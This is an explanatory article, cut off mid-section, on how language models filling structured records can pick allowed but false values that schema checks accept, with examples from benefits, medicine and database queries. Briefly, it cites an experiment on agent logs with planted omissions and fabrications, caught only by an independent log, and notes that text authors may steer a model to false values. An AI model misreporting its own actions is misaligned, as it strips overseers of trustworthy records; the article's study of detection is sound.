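# Misclassified conditions in AI decision systems, and why structural checks miss them

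## What is a misclassified condition?

Organisations use software to make routine decisions about people, such as whether a benefit continues or whether a kitchen may send a dish to a customer with an allergy. The rules for these decisions depend on *conditions*, which are facts about each case, for example that a claimant refused an appointment. A language model can establish these conditions by reading a letter, chat or case file and filling in a short structured *record*. The software then applies the rules to that record.

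A *misclassified* (or "misread") *condition* is one recorded with a value that is allowed but false for the case. The record is complete, and every field has the right type.

Whether a condition is misclassified depends on the facts of the case, not on the text the model reads. If a claimant's letter gives a wrong date and the model copies it accurately, the record is still false. In most misclassifications, though, the text is correct and the model picks the wrong value from the list.

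### One decision from letter to payment

In an invented example, a benefit office stops payments to claimants who refuse an appointment. It keeps paying claimants who had good cause to miss one or did not receive the notice in time, and books them a new appointment. One claimant, who missed an appointment on 10 March, truthfully writes to the office, "The notice reached me the day after the appointment."

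The office's software passes this source text to a language model, with an instruction to choose the reason for the absence from four allowed values: `refused`, `good_cause`, `not_notified` and `unknown`. The model writes a record in JSON, a text format in which programs exchange named fields and their values:

```json
{
  "claim_id": "C-1047",
  "appointment_date": "2026-03-10",
  "attended": false,
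  "reason": "refused"
}
```

A program called a validator now compares the record with a *schema*, a formal description of the fields, types and allowed values that a record may have. This comparison is the *structural check*. The office's schema looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "claim_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{4}$" },
    "appointment_date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
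    "attended": { "type": "boolean" },
    "reason": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["refused", "good_cause", "not_notified", "unknown"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["claim_id", "appointment_date", "attended", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

With this schema, the validator tests the following:

- The record is an object, meaning a set of named fields.
- All four fields are present, and there is no fifth.
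- `claim_id` is a string made of the letter C, a hyphen and four digits.
- `appointment_date` is a string. Whether it must also be a real date depends on the validator's settings, because `format` is mainly an annotation and only optionally a test.
- `attended` is either true or false.
- `reason` is one of the four listed strings.

The record passes every test. The software then applies the rule and stops the payment because `attended` is false and `reason` is `refused`. If `reason` had been `not_notified`, the payment would have continued.

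Only the model had the letter as input. Every later step used the record and ran as designed. The office's logs would show a valid record and a correctly executed rule, so an engineer looking for a malfunction would find none.

The schema is written in a language also called JSON Schema. The published specification, JSON Schema (2020), puts keywords such as `type` under the heading "A Vocabulary for Structural Validation". *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft still in progress at the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes a schema as a grammar, meaning a list of rules that determines which inputs belong to a set. The benefit office's set contains both the record above and the same record with `not_notified` in place of `refused`, so the check accepts either one, whichever is true.

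### Four questions about the same record

People often call a record "valid" or "correct" without saying in which respect. Either word can refer to any of four separate questions, and answering each one requires different material.

| Question | What a check has to consult | A record that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does it parse? | The syntax of JSON | The closing brace is missing |
| Does it fit the schema? | The schema | `reason` is `"notice_late"`, which is not on the list |
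| Does it agree with the domain rules? | Other fields, a database or a written policy | `reason` is `"refused"`, but the office's mail log shows delivery on 11 March |
| Is it true of the case? | The letter and, if need be, further evidence | `reason` is `"refused"`, and the notice came too late |

Commercial products already separate parsing from fitting the schema. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* describes two features of the company's programming interface. "JSON mode" makes the model produce text that parses, but does not guarantee which fields it contains. "Structured Outputs" makes the text fit a schema that the developer supplies, so it includes every required field and uses only allowed values. According to the guide, the text may not fit if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches the length limit before finishing. The guide also warns that outputs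 that fit the schema "can still contain mistakes" and advises developers to adjust their instructions, add examples or split the task.

A *domain rule* adds knowledge that the schema lacks. The office might allow a record of `refused` only if the mail log shows delivery before the appointment. That rule would have stopped the false record if the office kept a mail log and somebody had thought to write the rule. But domain rules can still accept a false record or reject a true one, for example if the postal service logged the wrong day.

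A *semantic check* tests whether the record is true of the case, which requires evidence besides the record. The letter is enough to show that `refused` has no support. To establish that `not_notified` is true, and not just that the claimant wrote it, the office might also need the postmark.

### Syntactic and semantic accuracy

The field of data quality, which deals with errors in databases, has separate terms for fitting the schema and being true. The standard ISO/IEC 25012 defines accuracy as the degree to which data correctly represent the true value of the intended attribute, and divides it into two aspects. *Accuracy*, a page on iso25000.com that reproduces the definition, describes syntactic accuracy as closeness to a set of values "considered syntactically correct" and semantic accuracy as closeness to a set "considered semantically correct".

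The wording for semantic accuracy is loose, since it mentions a set of correct values instead of the expected single true value. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, and its semantic check tests whether a value equals the true value it should represent. In the paper's terms, `refused` is syntactically accurate because it belongs to the allowed domain, but semantically inaccurate because it is not what happened.

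*On the Automated Processing of User Feedback* (2024) gives an example from another field, in which a user reports a fault in an app and names the version. If no such version exists, the error is syntactic, and a program can find it with a list of versions. If the version exists but the user was running a different one, the error is semantic, and finding it requires *ground truth*, meaning independent knowledge of the right answer. The paper also notes that rules discovered in the data can turn some semantic errors into syntactic ones. The benefit office's mail-log rule does this for one kind of false refusal.

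Jung and colleagues measured how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. They split HOSP, a 1,000-row benchmark table for data cleaning, into five parts. Their software learned what correct data look like from four clean parts and then scored the fifth, to which they had added errors. In one version of the test, they replaced half the values in each affected column with other values from the same column. Each replacement was therefore a plausible entry in the wrong row, which closely resembles a misclassified condition.

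The syntactic score, which counted a value as accurate if it occurred in the clean data, fell by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the semantic score fell by 0.567. When the researchers introduced typing errors instead, the syntactic score fell by 0.488. The syntactic metric could therefore detect typing errors, but not a familiar value in the wrong place.

The semantic score is an imperfect estimate, because it came from a language model that judged each value in the context of its row. Only half the values were wrong, so a fall of more than 0.5 implies that the model also rejected some values that were still right.

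The same experiment included something close to a domain rule. The software searched the clean data for pairs of columns where one value determines the other, as a postcode might determine a city, then tested whether the corrupted rows followed the same pairings. The score on this test fell by 0.887. The result is impressive, but it depends on a table whose columns repeat one another's information, and Jung and colleagues concede that HOSP is not the most realistic dataset. Such a method would have very little basis for checking `reason` in a benefit record where no other field bears on it.

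### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program called a decoder picks one. In *constrained decoding*, the decoder first works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits the schema. It then sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026, *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*). If p(t) is the model's probability for a permitted token t, and P is the total probability of all permitted tokens, the new probability of t is p(t)/P.

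*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) compares two tools that find the permitted tokens in different ways. Outlines converts the schema into a finite-state machine, which tracks the current position in the record and what may follow. XGrammar compiles the schema into a grammar and marks the permitted tokens in a string of bits.

Some invented numbers show what this does to the benefit record. Suppose that each possible reason is a single token and that the model, having processed the letter, gives these probabilities:

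| Value | Before the constraint | After the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| `notice_late` (not allowed) | 0.40 | 0 |
| `refused` | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| `not_notified` | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| `good_cause` | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| `unknown` | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Without the constraint, a decoder that always takes the most probable token would have written `notice_late`. The validator would have rejected the record, and the office would have known that something was wrong. Under the constraint, the same decoder writes `refused`, and the record passes without alerting the office to the error. The odds between `refused` and `not_notified` are three to two with or without the constraint, because the schema adds no information about the letter.

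It is harder to say how often that happens in practice, and the small experiments available give differing results. Chavan ran five small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 hand-made tasks. Constrained decoding raised every model to 100% schema validity, from as low as 78.6%, and the content improved too. Many of the original errors were type errors, such as a price written as the text "4.98" instead of the number, and the constraint fixed all of these. It did not fix one case where the task required a web search followed by an email and the smallest model wrote only the search. The schema allowed a single action, so the incomplete record was valid.

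In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, once with the format only described in the prompt and once under constrained decoding. Every entry fitted the schema both times, but accuracy fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with the constraint. One request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry that a calendar program would have accepted, with a duration of 180 minutes and every other field correct.

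Ray argues that a rigid format takes away the room a small model needs to work out the answer. He recommends letting the model reason freely and imposing the schema afterwards. He may be right in general, but 102 of the 104 failures under the constraint were errors in the duration alone, which looks more like a quirk of one model with one field than a broad loss of ability. Both papers are single-author preprints about very small models. They show that a constraint can change the content of a record, for better or worse, but give little guidance on how large the effect is in the much larger models that companies offer as a service.

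### Faults with the same result

A claimant whose payment stops cannot tell from that alone what went wrong. A misclassified condition is one possible cause, and three others are easy to confuse with it.

The record may be *malformed*, for example because the `reason` field is missing or contains the invalid value `notice_late`. If the software treats the failed check as a missed obligation and stops the payment, the claimant suffers the same harm, but the fault is visible and a second attempt by the model may well fix it. Ray distinguishes invalid JSON, schema errors and wrong answers in a valid schema, and notes that retries help with invalid JSON but not with wrong answers in valid form.

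The *rule* may be badly written. Suppose the record correctly contains `not_notified`, but the office's rule stops payment for everyone who fails to attend, whatever the reason. The model has made no mistake, so the office has to change the rule rather than improve the model.

The office may instead have a sound rule and *apply it wrongly* to a correct record. A programmer might have written the rule to look for `not-notified`, with a hyphen, so the correct value in the record doesn't match. The system then applies the default, which is to stop the payment. In this case, the code needs fixing.

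An investigator can tell these cases apart by putting the true value into the record and rerunning the remaining steps. If the payment now continues, the misclassified condition was the cause. If it still stops, the rule or its application is at fault, possibly along with a misreading.

The boundary is less clear for conditions that already contain a judgement. The date a notice arrived is a matter of fact, but whether a sick child counts as `good_cause` depends on the office's policy. A model that fills in that value reads the letter and applies part of the rule in one step, so reviewers could fairly call a wrong value either a misread condition or a misapplied policy. Before counting such errors, they have to decide whose reading of the policy defines the true value.

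Some misclassified conditions do no harm at first. In the invented office, `good_cause` and `not_notified` both lead to continued payment and a new appointment, so confusing them doesn't change the immediate outcome. But the false value stays on file. If the office later limits claimants to two absences with good cause a year, a claimant who never received a notice but was recorded as `good_cause` will have one fewer absence left.

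## Why can a structural check not detect it?

The benefit office's validator ran every test in its schema and still accepted a false record. More tests of the same kind might not have helped, because a true record for that claim could look identical.

### Two histories of one claim

Claim C-1047 could have either of two histories. In one, the notice arrives a week before the appointment, the claimant writes that she has decided not to go, and the model correctly records `refused`. In the other, the notice arrives a day late and the model wrongly records `refused`. All other fields have the same values, so the two records are identical.

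The argument then has four steps:

1. A structural check is a function of the record alone. It takes the record and returns "accept" or "reject", and no other fact about the case can affect the result.
2. The real refusal and the late notice produce the same record.
3. The check therefore returns the same verdict for both.
4. The office needs the check to accept the record of a real refusal, which is true and complete. The check therefore also accepts the false record.

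The office could avoid this only by rejecting both records, for example by removing `refused` from the allowed values. The model would then be unable to record any refusal, whether false or real.

None of these steps depends on how sophisticated the check is. A second language model that received the record without the letter might reject half of all records marked `refused` because refusals are rare, but it could not reject the false record more often than an identical true one. A digital signature doesn't help either, because it can show that nobody has altered the record since the model wrote it, but this record was false from the start.

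Comparing many records gives the office slightly more evidence than checking each one separately. If refusals suddenly rose from 5% to 30% of missed appointments, the office would have good reason to suspect the model. It would still have to read the letters to find out which records were wrong.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a version of this argument for claims that organisations make about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools), such as the claim that a person approves every external email. An auditor's rule returns a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable" on the claim. Zhao calls the rule *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim holds and "contradicted" only when the claim fails. If two histories leave the same records but the claim holds in only one, a sound rule must return "undecidable", because either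 of the other verdicts would be wrong in one history.

A schema validator can only accept or reject a record. Acceptance reliably shows that the record fits the schema, but not that the record is true.

A further record from an independent writer can separate the two histories. If an agent leaves an unapproved email out of its own log, the mail gateway's log can still reveal it. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications in an agent's log. A hash chain, which links each log entry to the previous one so that later changes become visible, flagged none of them, while a log outside the agent's own software flagged all 28.

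### Check digits

Some formal checks work so well that people can easily expect too much of the others. A *check digit*, for example, is an extra digit at the end of a code, such as a bank card number, that a program can compute from the other digits.

Suppose the benefit office gave each reason a three-digit code, chosen so that three times the first digit plus the other two digits is a multiple of ten. The code for `refused` could be 213, since 6 + 1 + 3 = 10, and the code for `not_notified` could be 471, since 12 + 7 + 1 = 20.

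If a clerk types 218 instead of 213, the sum is 15 and the software rejects the code. The test catches every error in a single digit, because changing one digit never changes the sum by a multiple of ten. But if the clerk misreads the letter and enters 213 for a claimant whose notice came late, the sum is 10 and the code passes.

Only 100 of the 1,000 possible three-digit codes satisfy the office's check-digit rule, so a typing error usually produces an invalid code, which the check catches. If someone chooses the wrong code from among the valid ones, the check cannot detect the mistake because the code still satisfies the rule. Similarly, a schema's list of allowed values rejects `refusd` but accepts `refused` even when that value is wrong.

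### What a guard has to observe

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) extends the argument from judging records to permitting actions. It studies *guards*, programs that permit or block an action based on what they can observe. The paper proves that some guard can permit every acceptable action and block every unacceptable one if and only if the available observations distinguish the situations that need different decisions.

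Alglave and Cousot give the example of an app that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The app has checked her draft and is about to mark it as ready. In one history the draft is unchanged, while in another Oma has edited a field and the edit was not recorded. The readiness service returns the same observation in both, so a guard that relies on it must either let the app mark the draft as ready in both histories or block it in both. A service that detects edits would return different observations. Alglave and Cousot point out that further computation on the unchanged log cannot reveal an unrecorded edit.

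The theorem also describes the best guard for a given set of observations, if the guard must never permit an unacceptable action. This guard permits an action only if the action would be acceptable in every situation that fits the observations.

If the benefit office's guard observed only the record, it would have to block every decision to stop a payment, because a record of `refused` always fits a case in which the notice came late. The office could block all these decisions, tolerate some wrongful ones, or let the guard observe more than the record.

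With the mail log, the guard could distinguish delivery on 3 March from delivery on 11 March, but not a claimant who received the notice from one whose neighbour received it by mistake. Each source of evidence distinguishes some pairs of situations, and the office needs a combination that distinguishes every pair requiring different decisions. Alglave and Cousot prove that deciding whether a given number of sources is enough is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

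These results depend on a list of possible situations that the guard's builders must supply. If the list omits the neighbour, the guard may be correct for every listed situation and still stop the wrong person's payment. The theorem also leaves out probabilities. An office might reasonably accept a guard that makes a few mistakes, but it would need to know how many.

Alglave and Cousot include a software test with three valid and five invalid cases. A check that only required a proposal to be an object of the right type admitted all eight, while the full set of checks admitted only the three valid cases. The test shows that a proposal can have the right type and still be invalid, but eight prepared cases cannot show how often either approach would fail in practice.

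### Brandes's study of decision records

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, examines a much fuller kind of record than the benefit office's. Each *decision record* documents how a person, body or rule settled an open question, such as which label an item in a dataset should carry. It includes the evidence, the rule, who decided, what the decision does not establish and how to challenge it. Brandes distinguishes four properties:

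| Property | Meaning | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | The record has the required structure and content, and its parts agree | Automatic checks on the record |
| Adequacy | The record is specific enough for a reader to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it | A reader |
| Fidelity | The record describes the decision truthfully | Something outside the record, such as another party's log |
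| Merits | The decision was right | A judgement about the rule, its application and the evidence |

How a misread condition should be classified depends on what the office's record is supposed to describe. Suppose the office acted on a refusal that the claimant never made. If the record describes how the office decided, it can be faithful, and the error concerns the merits of the decision. If the record is supposed to describe what happened to the claimant, it is false. A structural check cannot detect the error in either case, because it tests only whether the record conforms to the required structure.

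To see what a schema can catch, Brandes made 164 variants of three invented decision records, each with a single defect. The schema, also Brandes's own work, gave these results:

| Defect | Variants | Rejected by the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Missing required property | 51 | 51 |
| Empty field that should answer a question about the decision | 60 | 0 |
| Missing field that the particular domain requires | 23 | 0 |
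| Contradiction or broken link between fields | 30 | 0 |

Three additional checks caught the other 113 variants by testing for missing domain fields, empty answers and inconsistencies such as evidence dated after the decision.

The schema rejected 31% of the variants, but this rate doesn't show how well the schema would work on real records, because Brandes chose the defects and designed 113 of them to fit the schema. Brandes also wrote the additional checks to catch those same defects. Brandes acknowledges these limitations and puts more weight on individual records that pass.

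In the emptiest record that the schema would accept, all 19 fields that should have explained the decision were blank. The additional checks rejected this record.

A more carefully falsified record passed all four checks. In the true version, annotators had split two to one over a label, and a model's suggestion agreed with the minority. The false version changed the disagreement to agreement and described the decision as unanimous. Brandes judged that a reader would also find the record adequate. Exposing the falsification would take something like the annotation platform's log.

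Another record passed all four checks while accurately documenting a wrong decision. The rule was to flag changes to a clinical trial's main outcome if they were made after enrolment began, but the system flagged a change made before the trial started. Because the record included the relevant dates, a reader could apply the rule again and find the mistake.

The benefit office's record contains only the word `refused`, so a clerk has nothing to compare it with. If the record also quoted the claimant's sentence about the late notice, the clerk could see the error at once. The validator would still accept the wrong value, because a schema can require a quotation but cannot check whether the quotation supports the chosen value.

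Brandes also examined 25 real statements from 25 online platforms, which EU law requires to give reasons when they restrict users' content. Eighteen statements had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked its grades, so another reader might count differently. The explanations were missing rather than false, but the statements show how easily an organisation can fill a required field without answering the question.

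### Can a richer schema solve the problem?

An obvious objection is that the benefit office has a very simple schema. It could add a yes-or-no field called `notice_in_time` and forbid `refused` whenever that field is false:

```json
{
  "if": {
    "properties": { "notice_in_time": { "const": false } },
    "required": ["notice_in_time"]
  },
  "then": {
    "properties": { "reason": { "not": { "const": "refused" } } }
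  }
}
```

A richer schema would catch some misreadings. If the model correctly identifies the notice as late but chooses the wrong reason, it would write `false` and `refused` in the same record, and the validator would reject it. The schema makes this error of meaning detectable as an error of form. Tests that compare more fields or consult a catalogue can catch other misreadings.

The objection is right, but the argument covers only false records that would be true in some other possible case. Under the office's rules, nobody can refuse an appointment after receiving the notice too late, so a check can reject a record that combines the two without rejecting any true record. But if the model misreads the whole letter and writes `true` and `refused`, the record matches that of a claimant who really refused, and the argument applies.

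The limit of a structural check therefore depends on what the record and schema contain. Each useful field reduces the number of different cases that can share a record. But a new field will not help much if the same model fills it in from the same letter and makes the same mistake.

To use the rule as a warning, the office should apply it after the model has finished the record. Suppose a constrained decoder enforces it while the model is writing, and `reason` comes before `notice_in_time`. If the model writes `refused`, the decoder has to rule out `false` for the next field, so the model must record that the notice came in time, even if the letter shows that it was late. If `refused` was an error that the rule should have exposed, the rule would instead force a second error consistent with the first.

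### What happens to malformed records?

Another objection is that a malformed record may be a sign that the model has misinterpreted the letter. Rejecting the record would then catch an error of meaning by accident. Constrained decoding would remove this warning but might leave the error.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Without constrained decoding, a model writes 1,000 records, of which 60 are malformed. The validator accepts the other 940, but 50 of those are wrong. With constrained decoding, all 1,000 records are valid, but 20 of the 60 that would have been malformed have the wrong value.

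| | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted records | 940 | 1,000 |
| Accepted and correct | 890 | 930 |
| Accepted and wrong | 50 | 70 |
| Pass rate | 94% | 100% |
| Share of accepted records that are wrong | 5.3% | 7.0% |

The office gains 40 correct records but also acts on 20 more false ones. An engineer who watches only the pass rate would see an improvement, from 94% to 100%.

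More generally, let m be the share of records that would be malformed without the constraint, e the error rate among the other records, and q the error rate among the repaired ones. The error rate after the repair is (1 − m)e + mq, which is higher than e whenever q is. In the invented office, e is 5.3% and q is 33%. The repair would raise the error rate if four or more of the 60 repaired records were wrong, and lower it slightly if only three were.

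Whether constrained decoding is the better choice also depends on how the office would otherwise handle malformed records. If a clerk read the 60 letters and got them all right, the office would have 950 correct records and 50 wrong ones, but this would take the clerk's time. If the software stopped payment whenever a record was malformed, constrained decoding might well be the kinder choice.

The calculation assumes that the constraint leaves the other 940 records unchanged. Ray's calendar experiment suggests that this assumption is not always safe, because accuracy fell even though every entry was valid both times.

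### Is malformed output really a warning sign?

Some evidence suggests that malformed output is a sign of a difficult input. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) studies models that turn sentences into formal representations of their meaning. In one set of runs, 8.8% of inputs failed structurally on all eight attempts. If each attempt had failed independently, the figure would have been 0.58%. After training with full supervision, 0.62% of inputs failed all eight attempts, whereas independent failures would give two millionths of a percent.

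The failures therefore cluster heavily on particular inputs, which random punctuation errors would not do. This is consistent with those inputs being hard for the model. It doesn't show that the model gets their meaning wrong, because an input might be hard only in form, for instance if it requires a long and intricate output.

Malformed output can also hide a correct reading, as with the receipt prices that two of Chavan's models wrote as text instead of numbers.

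*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives four similar examples from models that call software tools. In each, the output had the right meaning but broke the schema, in one case by miscapitalizing a field name, and the constraint fixed all four. Three other examples had wrong values that fitted the schema, so the constraint left them unchanged. These are selected illustrations, so they do not show which outcome is more common.

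A repair can also produce a valid but useless result. On Chavan's search-and-email task, another small model under the constraint produced both actions with all the required fields and received full marks, even though the body of the email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) reports that the constraint sometimes corrected an answer by ruling out invalid characters, but on some school mathematics problems it led the model to put the wrong value in the final-answer field. The paper does not provide a full statistical analysis of these failures.

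*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) reports mixed results from a restaurant-ordering test. For one model, enforcing the schema made 94 more of 300 orders valid but only 13 more fully correct, a gain that could be due to chance. This would make sense if many of the malformed orders came from requests the model had misinterpreted. However, the model accepted fewer orders that it should have stopped, 25 instead of 40, so enforcing the schema did not make it more dangerous.

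The output format can affect how many errors remain visible. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained small models to turn pizza orders into structured data. When one model wrote JSON, 0.3% of its outputs were unreadable to the ordering software, but 14.9% were readable and wrong. With a format made of ordinary words, 4.6% were unreadable and 4.5% were readable and wrong.

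The word format made errors visible and also reduced them. If every unreadable order had instead been readable but wrong, the total would have been 9.1%, still well below the figure for JSON. The model seems to have interpreted orders more accurately when it could write the result in familiar words. Ahmed and colleagues did not test constrained decoding, so their results don't directly show what a repair would do.

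The concern is therefore plausible but unproven. A direct test would be to rerun the inputs for which a model writes malformed records, this time under the constraint, and compare their error rate with that of the other inputs. None of the results above include that comparison, and the answer probably depends on the task. For example, a price in quotation marks is little evidence of whether the model understood a receipt, but an invented reason such as `notice_late` may mean that the office's list of reasons does not fit the letter.

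The benefit office can keep its records valid and still get the warning. Its decoder could log each time it blocks the token that the model would otherwise have written, and the office could send those cases to a clerk. In the earlier example, the log would have shown that the model would have written `notice_late`. The office would have to test whether flagged records are wrong more often than others. Even if they are, the log would miss every case in which the model gave a high probability to an allowed but false value.

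## Which kinds of condition are misread, and with what results?

Misread conditions fall into several recurring kinds, and the table gives an invented example of each. A schema could allow every recorded value, so a structural check would accept them all.

| Kind | Source text | Recorded value | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I did not turn down the job." | `job_offer`: `declined` | The benefit office cuts the payment |
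| Scope | "Penicillin and aspirin both give me a rash." | `penicillin_allergy`: `false` | The pharmacy dispenses penicillin |
| Exception | "I can come any day except Tuesday." | `available_tuesday`: `true` | The office books a Tuesday, and the claimant misses it |
| Time | "I worked there until February." | `employed`: `true` | The office stops an unemployment benefit in March |
| Whose condition it is | "My mother had breast cancer." | `breast_cancer`: `present` | An insurer charges the daughter as a cancer patient |
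| Unit | "He weighs 44 pounds." | `weight_kg`: `44` | The clinic calculates more than twice the right dose |
| Unverified condition recorded as unmet | "The bank is still preparing my statement." | `income_below_limit`: `false` | The office rejects the claim |
| Default for an unclassified code | Absence code `M7`, which nobody has matched to a reason | `reason`: `refused` | The office stops the payment |

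In most of these rows, the wrong value has some basis in the source. The source does contain the words "breast cancer" and the number 44, but the model has left out the phrase that determines what they mean, such as "my mother" or "pounds". A program that searched the source for the recorded term would find it and seem to confirm the error.

In the last two rows, the source does not show whether the condition is met. The bank statement might show an income above or below the limit, and the office cannot know which until it arrives. `M7` is a new code that nobody has decided means a refusal, but an old instruction makes the software treat any unfamiliar code as `refused`. The programmer could just as easily have made `good_cause` the default, and the office would then pay some people who did refuse.

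One sentence can contain several kinds of condition. "I haven't worked since February, except for two days in May" combines a negation, a date and an exception, and a model has to interpret all three to record whether the claimant worked in May.

The harm depends on the direction of the error as well as its kind. If a pharmacy wrongly records a penicillin allergy, the patient gets a different antibiotic, which may work slightly less well. If it wrongly records no allergy, the patient may have a dangerous reaction. An overall error rate would count these two mistakes equally.

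In all these examples the mistake is accidental, but whoever writes the text a model reads may also be able to steer the model to a false value that is allowed.

### Negation, time and family history in medical notes

Researchers in medical computing have long studied some of these kinds, because doctors' notes mention many conditions that the patient does not have. A doctor may name an illness to rule it out, or to record that a parent had it. The researchers use the term *assertion status* for how the doctor describes a condition in a note, for example as present, absent or only possible.

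*Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model to choose one of five statuses for a condition and return it in JSON. The prompt has an example for each:

- `present`: "He has a fractured ankle."
- `absent`: "He did not suffer from pain."
- `hypothetical`: "Adults above 70 are at greater risk of cancer."
- `possible`: "Possible fracture."
- `associated_with_someone_else`: "Her mother has breast cancer."

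If a model returns `present` for the last sentence, the record is valid, but it gives the daughter her mother's cancer.

The list has no value for a past illness. If a note reads "She had pneumonia as a child", the model has to choose something like `present` or `absent`, and either could mislead a doctor who later sees only the record. A better model would not help much, because the people who wrote the list left out the right answer.

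*ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions about hospital records, contains 3,943 links to clinical facts for 43 patients. Of these, 618 (15.7%) have a status other than present, including 442 absent conditions, 94 possible ones and 71 from the patient's past. Software that treated every mentioned condition as present would be wrong about roughly one in six.

*ClinicalBench* also cites results for two older programs that detect negation. When NegEx marked a condition as negated, it was right 94.5% of the time, but it found only 77.8% of the negated conditions. NegBio was right 96.3% of the time and found 85.7%. The missed conditions matter more here, because software that relied on NegEx would have treated the 22% it missed as illnesses the patient had.

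The classifier in *ClinicalBench*, whose cues include phrases such as "family history of", seems to do better. Its F1 score on negation was 0.970, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the two measures above and 1 is perfect. The F1 scores for NegEx and NegBio work out to 0.85 and 0.91, but they come from different notes, so the comparison is rough. On family history, the classifier scored 0.900, but the sample contained only ten such cases, so one more mistake would have lowered the score noticeably.

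In 11 of its 20 errors, the classifier marked a condition as `possible` because of a nearby word such as "likely", while physicians judged the condition to be present. Despite these errors, the system that used the labels scored 16.1 percentage points higher on average than the comparison system on questions that depended on assertion status.

### Database queries that run and return the wrong rows

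Researchers can also study misread conditions in database queries, because they can run a query and compare its result with the right one. In *text-to-SQL*, a language model translates a question in everyday language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Conditions in the question become *filters*, which determine the rows the database returns.

Suppose a shop wants to offer a discount to customers who have not ordered since 1 June. In the code below, the first query is correct and the second inverts the filter:

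```sql
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE last_order < '2026-06-01';
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE last_order >= '2026-06-01';
```

The database runs both without an error. With the second query, the shop would send the discount only to customers who are still buying.

*TAHOE* (2026) separates syntax errors, which the database rejects, from semantic errors like this one. In its example of a semantic error, the query returns only one row although the user also wanted ties.

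A query can also miss people if the model misjudges how many a name refers to. *SQLens* (2025) gives the example of a query for the badges of users called Pierre, which uses an equals sign as if there were only one. If several users have that name, SQLite, a widely used database program, matches only the first. Nothing in the result indicates that the other Pierres' badges are missing.

Negation can go wrong even in a benchmark's answer key. *SpotIt* (2025) describes a reference query that should have excluded patients whose value for RNP, a laboratory test, was either `-` or `+-`. The query contained this filter:

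```sql
rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

This condition resembles the English phrase "is not - or +-", but the database applies "not equal" only to the first value, so patients with `+-` remain in the results. The model's query correctly excluded both values. The benchmark's usual test, which runs both queries and compares their results, had not detected the difference. *SpotIt* revealed it with a small database containing one patient whose value was `+-`.

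In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) measured how often queries ran but returned the wrong result. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, 500 questions about a sample business database. They tested it in several setups, including one with no information about the database, one with a handwritten description of its tables and columns, and one with SAL. SAL looks up the real table and column names, gives the model the ones that seem relevant, and checks the names in the resulting query.

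| Result of 500 questions | No description | Handwritten description | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query failed to run | 488 | 25 | 13 |
| Query ran, right result | 11 | 310 | 313 |
| Query ran, wrong result | 1 | 165 | 174 |

Without a description, the model invented table and column names, and the database rejected almost every query. Both kinds of description made the model far more useful but also exposed the user to many more hidden errors. With SAL, 36% of the queries that ran returned the wrong result. Constrained decoding can also increase hidden errors when it repairs malformed records, although the change here was much larger.

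The researchers estimate that 15–20% of the 174 wrong queries inverted or dropped a filter, especially when the question contained a negation or a relative time expression. That would be about 26 to 35 queries, or 5–7% of all the questions. They attribute another 15–20% to wrongly joined tables and 60–70% to errors in grouping or totalling data. The filter figure is rough, because these shares come from an inspection of the outputs and the paper gives ranges instead of exact counts.

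Mishra and colleagues also told the model when its result was wrong and let it try again, but this fixed none of the 174 queries. A newer model might do better. The results may also not carry over to other databases, because the same team wrote the questions and designed SAL with this database in mind.

*UniQL* (2026) compares several database systems and finds a larger role for filters. Among the queries that failed, errors in values and filters were the largest group for seven systems, including SQLite, MySQL and Spark. This group covers missing and unnecessary conditions, which are close to the misreadings in the table above, but also wrong search terms, mishandled blank values and mistakes about ties. The result therefore suggests that filters are a common weak point, but it doesn't show how many conditions the models misread.

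### Indiana's "failure to cooperate"

The invented benefit office closely resembles a real state agency in Indiana, which denied people benefits for "failure to cooperate" years before language models came into use. The agency relied on fixed rules and clerical work, with software that scheduled interviews and stored scanned documents.

In December 2006, Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help run food stamps (SNAP), a cash benefit for poor families (TANF) and Medicaid, which pays medical costs for people on low incomes. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) describes how call centres and online forms replaced local caseworkers. Staff took tasks from a computerised queue, so claimants spoke to a different person each time they called. By May 2008, the system covered 59 of the state's 92 counties.

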